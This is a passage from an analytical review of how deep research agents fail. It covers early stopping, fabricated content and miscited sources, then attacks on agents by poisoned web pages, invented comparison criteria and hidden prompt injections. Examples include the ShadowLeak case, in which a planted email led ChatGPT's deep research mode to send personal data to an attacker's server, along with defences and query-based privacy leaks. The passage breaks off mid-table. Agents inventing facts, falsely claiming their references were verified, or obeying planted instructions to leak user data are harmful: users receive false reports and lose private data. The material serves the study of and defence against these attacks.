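The local test takes the collected pages as given, so it cannot show whether an agent should have searched for more. Yu and colleagues studied this by having GPT-5 read the records of whole runs. They put GPT-5 mini and MiroThinker-30B, an open model trained for research, into the same search agent and gave each 403 questions from four benchmarks. Added up across the benchmarks, the labels were:

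| Main failure | GPT-5 mini | MiroThinker-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before it had enough evidence | 174 | 18 |
| Sent vague, badly aimed or repeated queries | 67 | 79 |
| Relied on snippets without opening the pages | 38 | 34 |
| Overlooked evidence it had already retrieved | 6 | 50 |
| Followed irrelevant pages or went in circles | 5 | 26 |
| No error | 113 | 198 |

GPT-5 mini stopped too early in 43% of its runs, and MiroThinker in about 4%. (MiroThinker's labels add up to 405, so its counts contain small errors.) Since both models had the same tools, the difference probably comes from the models. Forcing the agent to keep searching might help GPT-5 mini, but it would do little for MiroThinker, which often had the evidence and overlooked it.

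The type of question also affects where errors enter. On BrowseComp, whose questions require facts that are hard to find, poor queries were the main failure in 41 of GPT-5 mini's 100 runs and 47 of MiroThinker's. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for general assistants, they were the main failure in 3 out of 103 runs for each model. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) labelled each failed run with the earliest stage at which it became unrecoverable and found a similar contrast. About 78% of failures on BrowseComp began with the choice of search direction, compared with only about 6% on GAIA, where more of the failures came when the agent put its answer together.

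For long reports, Yu and colleagues ran two deep research systems on the 100 questions in DeepResearch Bench. A report could have more than one failure.

| Failure in the report | Open Deep Research with GPT-5 | Step Deep Research with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted from the question or its instructions | 51 | 7 |
| Filled gaps with content that the evidence did not support | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored contradictions or relied too heavily on one source | 10 | 23 |
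| No error | 44 | 13 |

The two systems differ in both model and design, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the different failures. But the failures often overlapped, since 27 of the 33 reports that ignored a contradiction or relied on one source also filled gaps with unsupported content.

One of the reports examined whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can have a measurable effect on its region's economy. The agent gave exact job and output figures from several studies it had failed to open, and it used internal placeholders as citations. It put direct spending for one airport at $153 million without mentioning that a search snippet had given $295 million. It also quoted two ratios of jobs to airline seats, which would give 2,500 or 5,700 jobs for 500,000 seats, but estimated 1,560. A reader might well have found the report convincing despite these errors, because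 it stayed on the question throughout.

### Fabrication when evidence is missing

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues at the phone maker Oppo classified the failures in about 1,000 reports from commercial and open-source systems. Five language models proposed categories, which human experts helped to refine into 14 types of failure. The most common was fabricated content, at 18.95% of all failures, followed by not gathering enough information, at 16.30%. These figures do not show what share of reports contained a fabrication.

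The two types tended to occur together, which fits the airport report. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes two examples from the study. One system claimed that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years, although such data are not public. Another listed 24 references and said it had verified them all, but several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of original research. When a system could not access a database it had planned to use, it often filled that part of the report with invented content instead of changing its plan.

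Gemini 2.5 Flash and human experts agreed well when sorting failures into three broad groups: reasoning, retrieval and generation. This does not show that they would agree on the 14 finer types, on which the 18.95% figure depends.

The study also introduced FINDER, a benchmark of 100 tasks with 419 checklist items. Its results show that a report can cover what the task asked for and still be poorly sourced. In December 2025, the open-source system MiroFlow, working in English, passed the most items (72.2%), but only 22.7% of its citations supported the text. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had the best citation accuracy (66.0%) and passed 57.5% of the items.

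FINDER's scores for each group of failures are harder to interpret. For E errors in D reports, the score is

S = D × cos((E ÷ D) × π/2).

A system with 29 errors across 100 reports still scores 89.8, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research's score for reasoning. The table lists the same score for generation. Gemini's three scores average 92, but the table lists their average as 72.89. The averages for most other systems are correct, so at least one of Gemini's numbers is probably wrong, which weakens the claim that it performed well at every stage.

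### Right answers from flawed runs

A model can answer a question correctly even when its run contains errors, because it may remember the answer, guess it, or recover from earlier mistakes. On XBench-DS, a Chinese search benchmark, GPT-5 mini answered 41 of 100 questions correctly, but the judge found only 19 of its runs free of error. So at least 22 correct answers came from flawed runs. The most common flaw was stopping too early, which affected 75 runs. Someone who received a correct answer from a flawed run might not be able to confirm it from the evidence the agent had collected, and an agent that stops early may get the next question wrong.

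Technical errors are an even weaker guide to whether an agent's answers are correct. On GAIA, 72% of MiroThinker's steps contained one, such as typing a page's address into a search engine instead of opening the page, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, only 25% of its steps contained one, but it answered 17% of the questions correctly.

Yu and colleagues found that agents with more error-free runs also tended to give more correct answers, and they took this as support for their categories. However, their judge had access to the correct answer, and its instructions defined success partly as retrieving everything the answer required, so the two measures would tend to rise together even if the judge were poor at spotting other flaws.

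A system can also get a high total score with a bad strategy. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six deep research systems on 25 short questions that had answers and 25 altered to have none. Salesforce's open-source system had the highest overall score, 40%. It rejected 80% of the impossible questions but answered none of the others correctly. OpenAI's system scored 28% on each kind, so its total was lower even though it was better at finding answers.

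### Whether the findings apply to commercial systems

People outside the companies can run the test by Hirsch and colleagues on a commercial product only if they have a record of what each agent received and wrote. Zhan and colleagues, who first posted their study in January 2026, worked instead from what the web interfaces displayed. They reconstructed the steps of five commercial systems, from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and xAI, and of a system from Salesforce. Their 100 questions included the 50 short ones. They chose most of the questions because two other agents had hallucinated heavily on them, so the study was a stress test and its results do not represent ordinary use.

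In the commercial systems, 10–15% of claims had no support in the recorded run. For another 7–13%, the system had retrieved a page that supported the claim but cited a different one. Both kinds of error also appear in the open-source systems. The 10–15% figure may be too high if the interfaces left out pages that the systems had read, because a claim based on such a page would count as fabricated.

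Only Google's and OpenAI's products showed enough of their work for the researchers to trace chains of errors. In both, more than 57% of the errors linked to later ones came in the first third of the run. The program linked two claims if the later one followed logically from the earlier one, which suggests that the mistake spread but does not prove it. Planned steps based on an earlier false claim were rare, at under 2% in every system that showed its plans.

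The studies also disagree somewhat about the role of the model. Hirsch and colleagues think the kind of error depends more on the model's ability than on how the agents are arranged. But when Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's system, the share of errors that occurred late in the run barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.7%, and the system still favoured evidence from early searches. That test covered only 20 questions. The two findings could both be right, because Zhan and colleagues measured when errors occurred, while Hirsch and colleagues looked at what kind they were.

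Unsupported claims and misplaced citations are therefore also a risk in commercial systems, but each component's error rate may be very different. AI-Q's figures come from a system that pairs GPT-5.2 as orchestrator with a much smaller model as researcher. Anthropic's lead agent cannot drop citations as AI-Q's orchestrator does, because the citation agent adds them afterwards. The citation agent could still cite the wrong page, and an outside tester would see only the mismatch in the finished report.

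## False and slanted sources that the agent accepts as evidence

A claim can match its cited page and still be false because the page itself is false. Source poisoning means deliberately placing false or slanted content where an agent will retrieve it as evidence. For example, a company that sells a blood pressure supplement might publish a page claiming that the product lowers blood pressure by 15 mmHg, which the agent then reads alongside the real trials.

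A web page can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. The agent draws conclusions from what it reads, so a false figure can change its report in the same way as a true one. Developers have built detectors for the instructions that some attackers hide in web pages, but these detectors find nothing in a page that only makes a false claim. True but distracting evidence can also cause errors. In an experiment that Luo and colleagues cite, it lowered the accuracy of search agents by 5.9 percentage points on average.

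Companies have a commercial reason to shape web content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, cite or recommend it. This is called generative engine optimisation (GEO), and like search engine optimisation, it ranges from legitimate editing to manipulation.

Search results also contain poor sources that nobody planted to mislead an agent. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) classified 8,933 top-ranked results and found that 4.3% came from content farms or similar sites. The researchers also asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 health questions with and without search. Search changed the model's yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

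### What an attacker controls and what changes

An attacker's access determines which obstacles stand between the false content and the agent. Luo and colleagues rank attackers by access and count how many of the 34 security studies in their review assumed each kind. Three kinds matter most for source poisoning:

| Access | Example | Main obstacle | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pages | A new site with product reviews | The pages must rank high enough for the agent to find them | 23 |
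| Existing pages | A comment on a popular forum thread | Moderators may remove the text | 3 |
| Search-result slots | An advertisement, or an entry from a compromised search service | The attacker must obtain the slot | 2 |

Most studies assume an attacker who has to compete for a place in the search results. Someone who edits a page that already ranks well avoids that competition and benefits from the page's reputation. None of the 34 studies tested an attacker who controls the search service or the program that fetches pages for the agent.

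The studies also count different outcomes as success. An agent may read the seller's page and ignore it, or cite it for something harmless, such as the recommended dose. It may repeat as fact the page's claim that the supplement lowers blood pressure by 15 mmHg. Or the page may change the conclusion, so that the report recommends this supplement over a better one. An attack that gets its page into almost every report may still change very few conclusions.

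### Edits to pages that agents already use

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that research agents repeatedly retrieve the same user-written pages, even though they write many different queries. They tested three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions covering 11 topics, with many differently worded questions per topic. Pages from Reddit, YouTube and six other platforms with user-generated content made up 17–23% of the addresses retrieved. On at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved at least one of these pages for more than one question. A single edit to such a page could therefore reach people who asked different questions.

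The researchers call their attack WARP. To test it without changing any real page, they put a program between each agent and its search service. Whenever the search returned the chosen page, the program added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. The results for one edited page per topic were:

| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the edited page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
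| Report cited the edited page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented entity | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, counting only runs where the page was returned | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract states that 38–51% of reports cited the attacker's content, and Luo and colleagues repeat this. In the detailed results, that range appears in the last row of the table. Over all runs, 34–61% of reports cited the edited page and 22–37% named the invented entity. The program counted a report if the name appeared anywhere in it, so the 22–37% range does not measure how often a report ranked the entity first.

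In this test, the agents saw only search snippets, which had about 25 words before the edit. The program always added the new text to the snippet, but a real search engine might show a different part of the page. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the agents received whole Reddit threads, with about 130 words added at the end of up to three threads per topic. The added text made up no more than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but 18–31% of reports named the invented entity.

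The topic also affected how often reports repeated the planted information. When the search returned the edited page, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. The researchers suggest that models are more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. Medical supplements were hard to target in the main test because few user-written pages appeared repeatedly in the search results. In another test, Co-STORM answered 460 questions adapted from Reddit communities that discuss supplements and similar compounds. The search returned the planted text in 99 runs, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) named a compound that does not exist.

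All three systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their reports. It is an old, small model, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

### One unreliable result among real ones

SafeSearch, by Dong and colleagues, tested a wider range of models by adding one made-up website to five real search results. (A separate project with the same name trains search agents to avoid harmful answers.) The 300 test cases use harmless questions and cover five risks, including misinformation, advertising and bias. An LLM judge decided whether each answer contained the harm that the website was meant to cause, and human reviewers agreed with the judge in more than 95% of the cases they checked.

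Between September and November 2025, the researchers ran 17 models in up to three arrangements. GPT-4.1-mini did worst. The website misled it in 90.5% of runs when it received the results of a single search, 77.8% when it could choose to search up to three times, and 57.4% in a deep research loop. The lowest rate was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could choose to search. Models that reason step by step before answering were generally harder to mislead. Misinformation that was hard to verify was the most harmful of the five risks.

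The number of searches explains much of the deep research loop's apparent safety advantage. When the researchers made GPT-4.1-mini search nine times in both multi-search arrangements, its failure rate was 46.2% in the deep research loop and 36.7% in the simpler one. When the model could stop early in the simpler arrangement, its failure rate stayed at about 74% even with nine searches available.

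This does not mean that more searching protects against every attacker. The made-up website appeared only in the first search, so each later search added only real results. In practice the same page may come back repeatedly, as it did in the WARP study. Luo and colleagues describe another experiment, *Breadcrumbing*, in which an attacker who could add one entry to every query's results did much better than one who planted a single page.

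The failure rates show how much models differ when they face the same false page. They don't estimate how often products mislead people, because Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which the website had misled Qwen3-8B in a trial run, and every test run contained an unreliable site. Readers may also have trouble noticing the failure. When models could choose whether to search, an LLM judge gave their answers an average helpfulness score of 92.2 out of 100 with the false website and 91.4 without it.

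### Pages that appear to confirm each other

An attacker can also supply the second source that a careful person would look for to check a doubtful claim. If a supplement seller publishes five reviews under different names, the agent finds five pages making the same claim, all from one company.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice this. Its benchmark, HAE-GEO, keeps the invented brand, the false claim and the number of planted pages the same, and changes only how well supported the claim appears. At the lowest level, a page asserts the claim without support. At the middle level, the claim appears in an ordinary guide or review. At the highest, the pages add apparent evidence such as ratings, certificates and customer feedback. Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions using 72,039 real pages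 and 770 planted ones per level.

The benchmark records whether an agent saw the false brand, treated it as a candidate, looked for independent evidence and recommended it at the end. Its main score is

fooled rate = runs where the agent saw and recommended the brand ÷ runs where the agent saw the brand.

An agent counts as fooled even if it recommends the brand only weakly, such as by calling it worth considering. A run counts as a recovery only if the agent first accepted the brand, then read new evidence from a source outside the attack, and finally did not recommend it.

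Bi and colleagues report that the agents became worse at recognising false evidence as the claim appeared better supported. Models that could search were less likely to recommend the false brand than models given all the documents at once, but they were not consistently better at recognising the false evidence. A user might then get a reasonable recommendation without a warning that some sources were fabricated. If the user asked a follow-up question about the false brand, the agent might still rely on those sources.

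### Planted pages that steer later searches

A planted page may also lead an agent to other pages by the same attacker, because what the agent reads can shape its later queries. For example, a page claiming a link between blood pressure and a rare mineral might prompt the agent to search for that mineral.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, measured this effect in GPT Researcher, an open-source deep research system. They wrote five linked documents for each of 25 questions and made them compete with real web results for a limited number of places. To score the damage, a model extracted 30 claims from each report and marked a claim as infected if it matched one in the planted documents. The score also gives each claim c a weight w(c), from 4 for a plain fact to 7 for a causal explanation and 8 for a claim that frames the whole topic:

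severity = Σ w(c) over infected claims ÷ Σ w(c) over all claims.

If a report has two plain facts, one causal explanation and one framing claim, and only the framing claim is infected, a simple count gives 1/4, or 25%. Severity weights each plain fact at 4, the causal explanation at 7 and the framing claim at 8, which gives 8/(4 + 4 + 7 + 8), or about 35%. The researchers chose these weights themselves and did not calibrate them against readers' judgments.

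With all five documents, the average severity was 26.4%. It was highest for questions about future trends (35.1%) and lowest for comparisons of methods (14.2%), perhaps because a structured comparison leaves less room to reframe the topic.

To find out whether the extra documents or the altered research plan did the damage, Pan and colleagues combined plans from some runs with planted documents from others:

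| Research plan taken from a run with | One planted document available | Five planted documents available |
|---|---|---|
| One planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the less affected plan, four more documents made no difference, probably because the agent rarely ran searches that would return them. With the more affected plan, severity rose from 14.1% to 22.8% even with only one planted document. The last cell has the same conditions as the normal run with five documents, but its severity is about three points higher than that run's 26.4%, so differences of a few points could be noise. The 8.7-point increase with one document is larger than that.

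The absolute scores are less certain than the comparison. The planted documents start from uncontroversial premises, some of which a report could include even without an attack. The paper lists a severity of zero for runs without an attack but leaves the component scores blank, so it is unclear whether anyone measured this overlap. The simulation also left out signals that a search engine might use to demote the planted documents, such as a site's reputation.

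### An invented criterion for comparison

Luo and colleagues' method, agenda seeding, promotes a product by influencing the agent's planning. In planted pages, the attacker introduces an invented criterion for judging such products and claims that the attacker's product leads on it, without claiming that the product is the best overall. An agent that accepts the criterion may then change its ranking even though it has read no false claim about the usual criteria.

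The researchers tested this in 3,520 runs with a closed collection of documents. For each of 20 real product types, such as robot vacuums, they invented five products and set their scores on four ordinary criteria. One product led on three of the four, so it was the right choice. The attacker's target was the third-best product. A language model wrote 18 honest pages about each product type, and a reduced version of the collection kept only six of those pages for the product type being tested.

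The agent searched in three rounds, took notes and wrote a short report with a ranking and a top pick. Each attack added three pages. One attack promoted the target directly, another also included a sentence addressed to AI assistants, and a third, agenda seeding, used the invented criterion. The figures below combine results from three models, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, with 100 runs for each condition.

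| Planted pages | Full collection: target on top | Full collection: right product on top | Reduced collection: target on top | Reduced collection: right product on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Direct promotion | 0% | 98% | 6% | 93% |
| Direct promotion with an instruction | 5% | 94% | 1% | 98% |
| Invented criterion | 16% | 80% | 28% | 64% |

Direct promotion almost never worked, although the agents read the promotional pages in every run and cited them in at least 99% of runs. Other sources contradicted the claim that the target was best, and the agents followed the majority. No genuine page mentioned the invented criterion, so nothing in the collection contradicted the planted pages about it.

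This result is compatible with the WARP study, in which a few promotional words got an invented name into many reports, because the two studies count different outcomes. An agent can easily add one more name to a list of restaurants, but it can make a product its top pick only by demoting another.

#### From a mention to a changed ranking

At least 96% of the reports in the agenda-seeding runs mentioned the invented criterion, but far fewer put the target first. DeepSeek's model included the criterion in every report but chose the target in only 2.5% of runs with the full collection and 7.5% with the reduced one. Qwen's model chose the target in 22.5% and 47.5% of runs, respectively, and Kimi-K3 chose it in 30% with either collection. The models therefore differed mainly in how much weight they gave the criterion after accepting it.

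The agents later searched for the criterion by name in 72% of runs with the full collection and 88% with the reduced one. They did not always need these searches to find the attacker's pages on the criterion, since in 82% of runs with the reduced collection they had already found them in the first round. Limiting the Qwen and DeepSeek agents to one round on the full collection cut the target's share of top picks from 12.5% to 6.2%, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Extra rounds may help this attack, whereas they reduced the influence of the single false website in the tests by Dong and colleagues.

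#### How far the result carries over

The products were fictitious, so the models could not use prior knowledge of brands. The attacker's three pages were also a large share of the evidence, making up one in seven of the pages on each product type in the full collection and one in three in the reduced collection. A popular product has far more coverage on the real web, although a niche product may not. A simple keyword-matching program ranked the pages, and a commercial search engine might have ranked the attacker's pages lower.

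The researchers also switched off the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. This may have made the attack look stronger, since reasoning models did better in the tests by Dong and colleagues. Luo and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that the attack is possible, and do not claim it would succeed as often against real products.

### Defences and what they cost

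The simplest defence is source filtering, which removes certain sites before the agent reads them. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-content platforms in Co-STORM. This stops edits on those platforms from reaching the agent, but it also removes honest first-hand accounts and lets through false pages on other sites. With the filter, Co-STORM retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question, down from 12.5, and did not search more to make up the difference.

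The paper's abstract describes this as a loss of quality, but the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. The researchers argue that the score mostly measures how well the model writes and would not reflect the loss of personal experience. They may be right, but their test gives little evidence that blocking made the reports worse.

Filtering by content keeps more sources but misses many false ones. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check every search result before the agent saw it. The filter caught 44.2% of the planted websites and roughly halved the failure rate. The same model had often trusted such sites when answering the question itself, so it seems easier to recognise an unreliable page when asked to look for one than to discount it during research. Zhang and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation, flagging unusual wording. It failed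 because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary forum comments, so the filter would tend to remove the genuine comments.

Luo and colleagues compared four other defences against agenda seeding. The first looks only for instructions addressed to an AI. Query anchoring drops follow-up queries that differ too much from the original question. A verification prompt tells the agent to cross-check its sources and distrust criteria that only a few of them mention. The researchers devised the fourth defence, provenance tagging. It marks pages that the agent found by searching for a concept that only one site had mentioned, and tells the agent not to base its conclusion on them.

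The results combine the Qwen and DeepSeek models and both collections, with 160 runs for each figure:

| Defence | No attack: right product on top | Agenda seeding: target on top | Agenda seeding: right product on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Instruction detection | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Query anchoring | 100% | 20.0% | 75.0% |
| Verification prompt | 86.2% | 8.8% | 66.2% |
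| Provenance tagging | 100% | 15.0% | 78.1% |

Instruction detection had no effect because the planted pages contained no instructions, but it made the models process about 69% more text.

Query anchoring, which filters the agent's search queries, reduced the share of runs in which the agent searched for the invented criterion from 75.6% to 54.4%, but it did not change how often the target came first. The filter removed only 39% of queries about the criterion, because a query about a new way to judge robot vacuums is still about robot vacuums. It also removed 9% of the agent's ordinary follow-up queries. In many runs, the first search had already found the planted pages.

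Pan and colleagues had better results with a different version of anchoring. Their system repeats the user's question in the prompt whenever the agent plans further research, and does not delete any queries. On ten questions, severity fell from 38.5% to 18.3%, and an automatic quality score for the reports rose from 0.50 to 0.62. Repeating the question may work well against documents that pull the research towards another subject. It would probably work less well against an invented criterion that seems relevant to the question, but neither study tested this.

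#### Prompts that ask for more checking

The verification prompt reduced the target's share of top picks the most, but largely by making the agent more reluctant to choose. With this prompt, the agent gave no top pick in 22.5% of the runs under attack and 12.5% of those without one. Luo and colleagues count this as a loss of usefulness, and the right product did come first less often. However, in the runs without an attack, almost all the lost correct picks were cases where the agent declined to choose rather than chose wrongly. Someone making an expensive or risky decision may prefer an agent that declines.

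Prompts that urge caution did not always help. Dong and colleagues found that a reminder about unreliable websites had little effect. In tests by Bi and colleagues, a cautious prompt made agents check more often, but an agent that had already accepted a false brand rarely rejected it after checking. An agent told to look for independent evidence still has to judge whether the pages it finds are independent.

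#### Tracing where an idea came from

Provenance tagging addresses that problem more directly by recording what prompted each search. Suppose one blog claims that a supplement should be judged by its "absorption index", and the agent searches for the term. Every page it finds will mention the index because the agent searched for it, so the number of pages isn't evidence that the index matters. The tag records that a single site prompted the search.

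In the experiment, tagging prevented eight wrong top picks in 160 runs and caused none. It did not reduce the share of correct picks when there was no attack. But it took effect in only 21% of the runs under attack, because in the rest the agent had already seen the criterion on more than one site or had not needed a separate search to find it. When the attacker introduced the criterion on two sites, the target still came first in 17.5% of runs, compared with 18.8% without tagging. Counting sites is a weak test of independence because one person can run several.

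### Evidence from the live web

Commercial deep research products are much harder to test. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed planted false sources and traced their effect on a commercial product's final report, though the review excluded news reports and company blogs. Such tests also raise an ethical problem, because outsiders would have to publish false content where other people could find it. The companies could test privately by adding false pages to the search results inside their own systems.

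Zhang and colleagues could examine only which pages the commercial products cited. For the same 176 questions, 623 of the 5,157 citations (12.1%) from a December 2025 version of Gemini Deep Research led to user-content platforms, compared with 3 of 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI's deep research system running on a version of o4-mini. Gemini therefore appears more exposed to edits on those platforms, but these figures don't measure whether either product would accept a false comment as evidence. OpenAI's system may also read such pages without citing them.

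The evidence is more direct for chatbots that search the web. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted fake reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then recommended it among their top choices, according to a South China Morning Post report that Bi and colleagues cite. The test took place on the live web, but a single case with an unknown brand cannot show how often such campaigns succeed, or whether a deep research system would have found the product suspicious.

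Dong and colleagues describe a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT. The code came from a scam page on the code-sharing site GitHub, and it exposed the private key to his funds.

Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2025 Wired article about chatbots and sanctioned Russian propaganda as one sign that people already manipulate what AI search systems say. After a draft of their paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said they had already seen posts written to influence AI answers, and they changed their moderation practices.

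## Instructions hidden in retrieved pages

A planted page can contain instructions to the agent as well as false claims. Suppose the supplement seller adds a line of white text on a white background that tells any AI model reading the page to leave out unfavourable trials. A person would see nothing unusual, but the agent's model may receive the line with the rest of the page. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for placing instructions to a model in content that it retrieves.

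The attack is possible because the application operator's rules, the user's question and untrusted retrieved pages all reach the model as one input, and the model has to work out which sentences to obey. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) explain in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that many applications have no reliable way to keep instructions separate from data. Ordinary software often does have one. For example, a program can pass a customer's name to a database in a field that the database will never run as a command, even if the customer types one. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to misplaced trust in the source of an instruction.

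### From the page to the agent's behaviour

An injection can cause three kinds of harm:

- **A distorted report.** The agent leaves out the unfavourable trials, or recommends the seller's product.
- **An unwanted action.** The agent sends an email, changes a file or fills in a form that the user did not ask for.
- **Private data sent out.** The agent passes something from the user's files or conversation to the attacker.

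Luo and colleagues note that most deep research systems only read the web, so the main danger is a bad report. But some newer products also send emails, fill in forms or write code, and others can read a user's private documents.

Several things have to happen before any of these harms occurs. The chance that one injection succeeds is roughly

P(page retrieved) × P(instruction reaches the model) × P(model follows it) × P(tools allow the result),

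where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If the agent retrieves the seller's page in 10% of runs, the hidden line survives conversion to text half the time, and the model follows it in 4% of those cases, the chance of a distorted report is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.2%. The last factor is 1 here because an agent needs no special permission to write a misleading sentence. For an email sent without the user's approval, the operator can bring that factor close to zero.

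Many experiments put the instruction directly into the model's input, so they measure only what happens after retrieval. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a search would retrieve planted text in the first place, using 11 standard document collections. Ordinary planted text never appeared among the top results for natural queries, but when the researchers tailored the text to a particular query, the search returned it almost every time. In one test, a single planted email led agents running on GPT-4o to send out secret login keys in over 80% of trials. The near-perfect retrieval rate may not carry over to the open web, because these searches ranked documents by similarity of meaning, whereas a web search engine may also consider a site's reputation. An attacker could also avoid having to get new text retrieved by editing a page that agents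 already retrieve.

### Injections on real web pages

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for known injection phrases, then used manual and semi-automated checks to remove tutorials and news articles that quoted them. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, across 285 of the crawl's 24.8 million hosts. Adding two databases of internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. These counts are probably too low, because the search could miss instructions in other languages or unusual wording, and a site might show its instructions only to AI agents.

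Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections in the crawl themselves, and many wanted to keep AI systems away from their content. The aims in the combined collection were as follows, with some injections counted under more than one aim:

| Aim | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random or corrupted output |
| Protect content | 4,093 | Do not reuse personal or copyrighted material |
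| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a telltale word in the reply |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Do something unrelated |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | Promote or cite this page |
| Extract private data | 13 | Reveal hidden settings or secrets |

Reputation manipulation is the most relevant of these to research reports because it includes 542 instructions to cite a page as a source, though these came from only two hosts. Attempts to steal data were very rare in this collection, which does not include private emails or pages that require a login.

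Human readers could not see 87% of the instructions. About 70% were in places that browsers never display, such as the technical headers that accompany a page, and many of the rest used tiny or low-contrast text. Many had also been online for a long time. Of the crawled pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

The researchers tested 100 different instructions of this kind by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the instruction in fewer than 2% of runs overall. With plain text the rate was 3.9%, and for the small models it was 8.0%. With the page's HTML code, or with a structured snapshot of the page as displayed, the rate was 1.1%.

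Plain text was probably the most dangerous format because it makes a hidden line look like any other sentence. It also drops headers, so some of the 100 instructions may never have reached the model in that format, and the rate among those that did could be higher than 3.9%. Developers who convert pages to plain text as a precaution need to remove hidden elements first, because the conversion erases the evidence that the text was hidden.

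The 5,200 runs tested summaries of single pages, so they do not show how often a complete research agent would change its report. In the agenda-seeding experiment, which did test reports, an instruction to AI assistants had almost no effect on which product came first.

### The attack on a connected mailbox

The most direct evidence about a commercial deep research system comes from *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware. It describes a 2025 test in which a user connected ChatGPT's deep research mode to Gmail and asked it to research the day's emails. One email contained hidden instructions. The agent read it, took an employee's name and address from another email, and sent them to a server that stood in for an attacker's. The user did not click on anything and saw no sign of the leak. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer could not have detected the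 leak in its own network traffic.

Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on September 3. Radware claims that the final version of its attack worked every time in repeated tests, but does not say how many tests it ran. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which prints part of the same email, gives a success rate of 50%. A shorter Radware overview also gives a rate of about half for a simple version of the attack, and says that more elaborate versions did much better. The 100% figure is uncertain, but even 50% would be serious for an attack that needs only one email.

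A web address can carry private details to whoever runs the site, because the site records each address that a visitor requests. To limit leaks of this kind, OpenAI lets an agent open an address automatically only if an independent web index has already recorded that exact address, according to its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). The index has no access to users' conversations, so it is unlikely to contain an address built around someone's private data. If the address is not in the index, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites, partly because a link on a trusted site can redirect to an untrusted one.

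The same mechanism covers searches and page visits in Deep Research. OpenAI acknowledges that the mechanism does not check whether a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by an independent security researcher, adds that small amounts of data could still leak and that some OpenAI developers might not use the check in their products.

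### Private information in search queries

An agent can also reveal information from private documents through its search queries, without any injection. For example, an agent with access to a company's files may need a fact from a private document to find another fact on the web. If it puts the private fact in a query, the search provider sees it, and anyone else who can observe the queries, such as the maker of a browser extension, may see it too.

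*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,001 tasks for measuring whether an agent's web searches reveal private information. Most of the tasks link questions about private company files with questions about public web pages, so that the agent needs the answer to one question for the next. In the paper's example, an agent first searches twice for a fictional supermarket's online traffic growth in 2020. It finds the answer, 15%, in a private file and then searches the web for something else connected with that percentage. None of the three queries states that the supermarket's traffic grew by 15%, but someone who sees all three can work it out.

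A language model played the observer. It saw only the web queries, in order, and the test measured three levels of leakage:

1. The observer can tell which questions the agent is researching.
2. The observer can answer specific questions about the private files.
3. The observer can state true facts from the files without being given any questions.

The main leakage rate counts a run if the observer fully or partly recovered at least one private fact, at the second or third level. All six open models in the first comparison leaked often. A prompt that warned them about privacy helped some much more than others. The prompt reduced leakage from 34.0% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, mainly because the agent searched the web less.

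The researchers then trained that model in two ways, rewarding it either for completing the research or for completing the research without leaking:

| Version of the model | Tasks with every answer right | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
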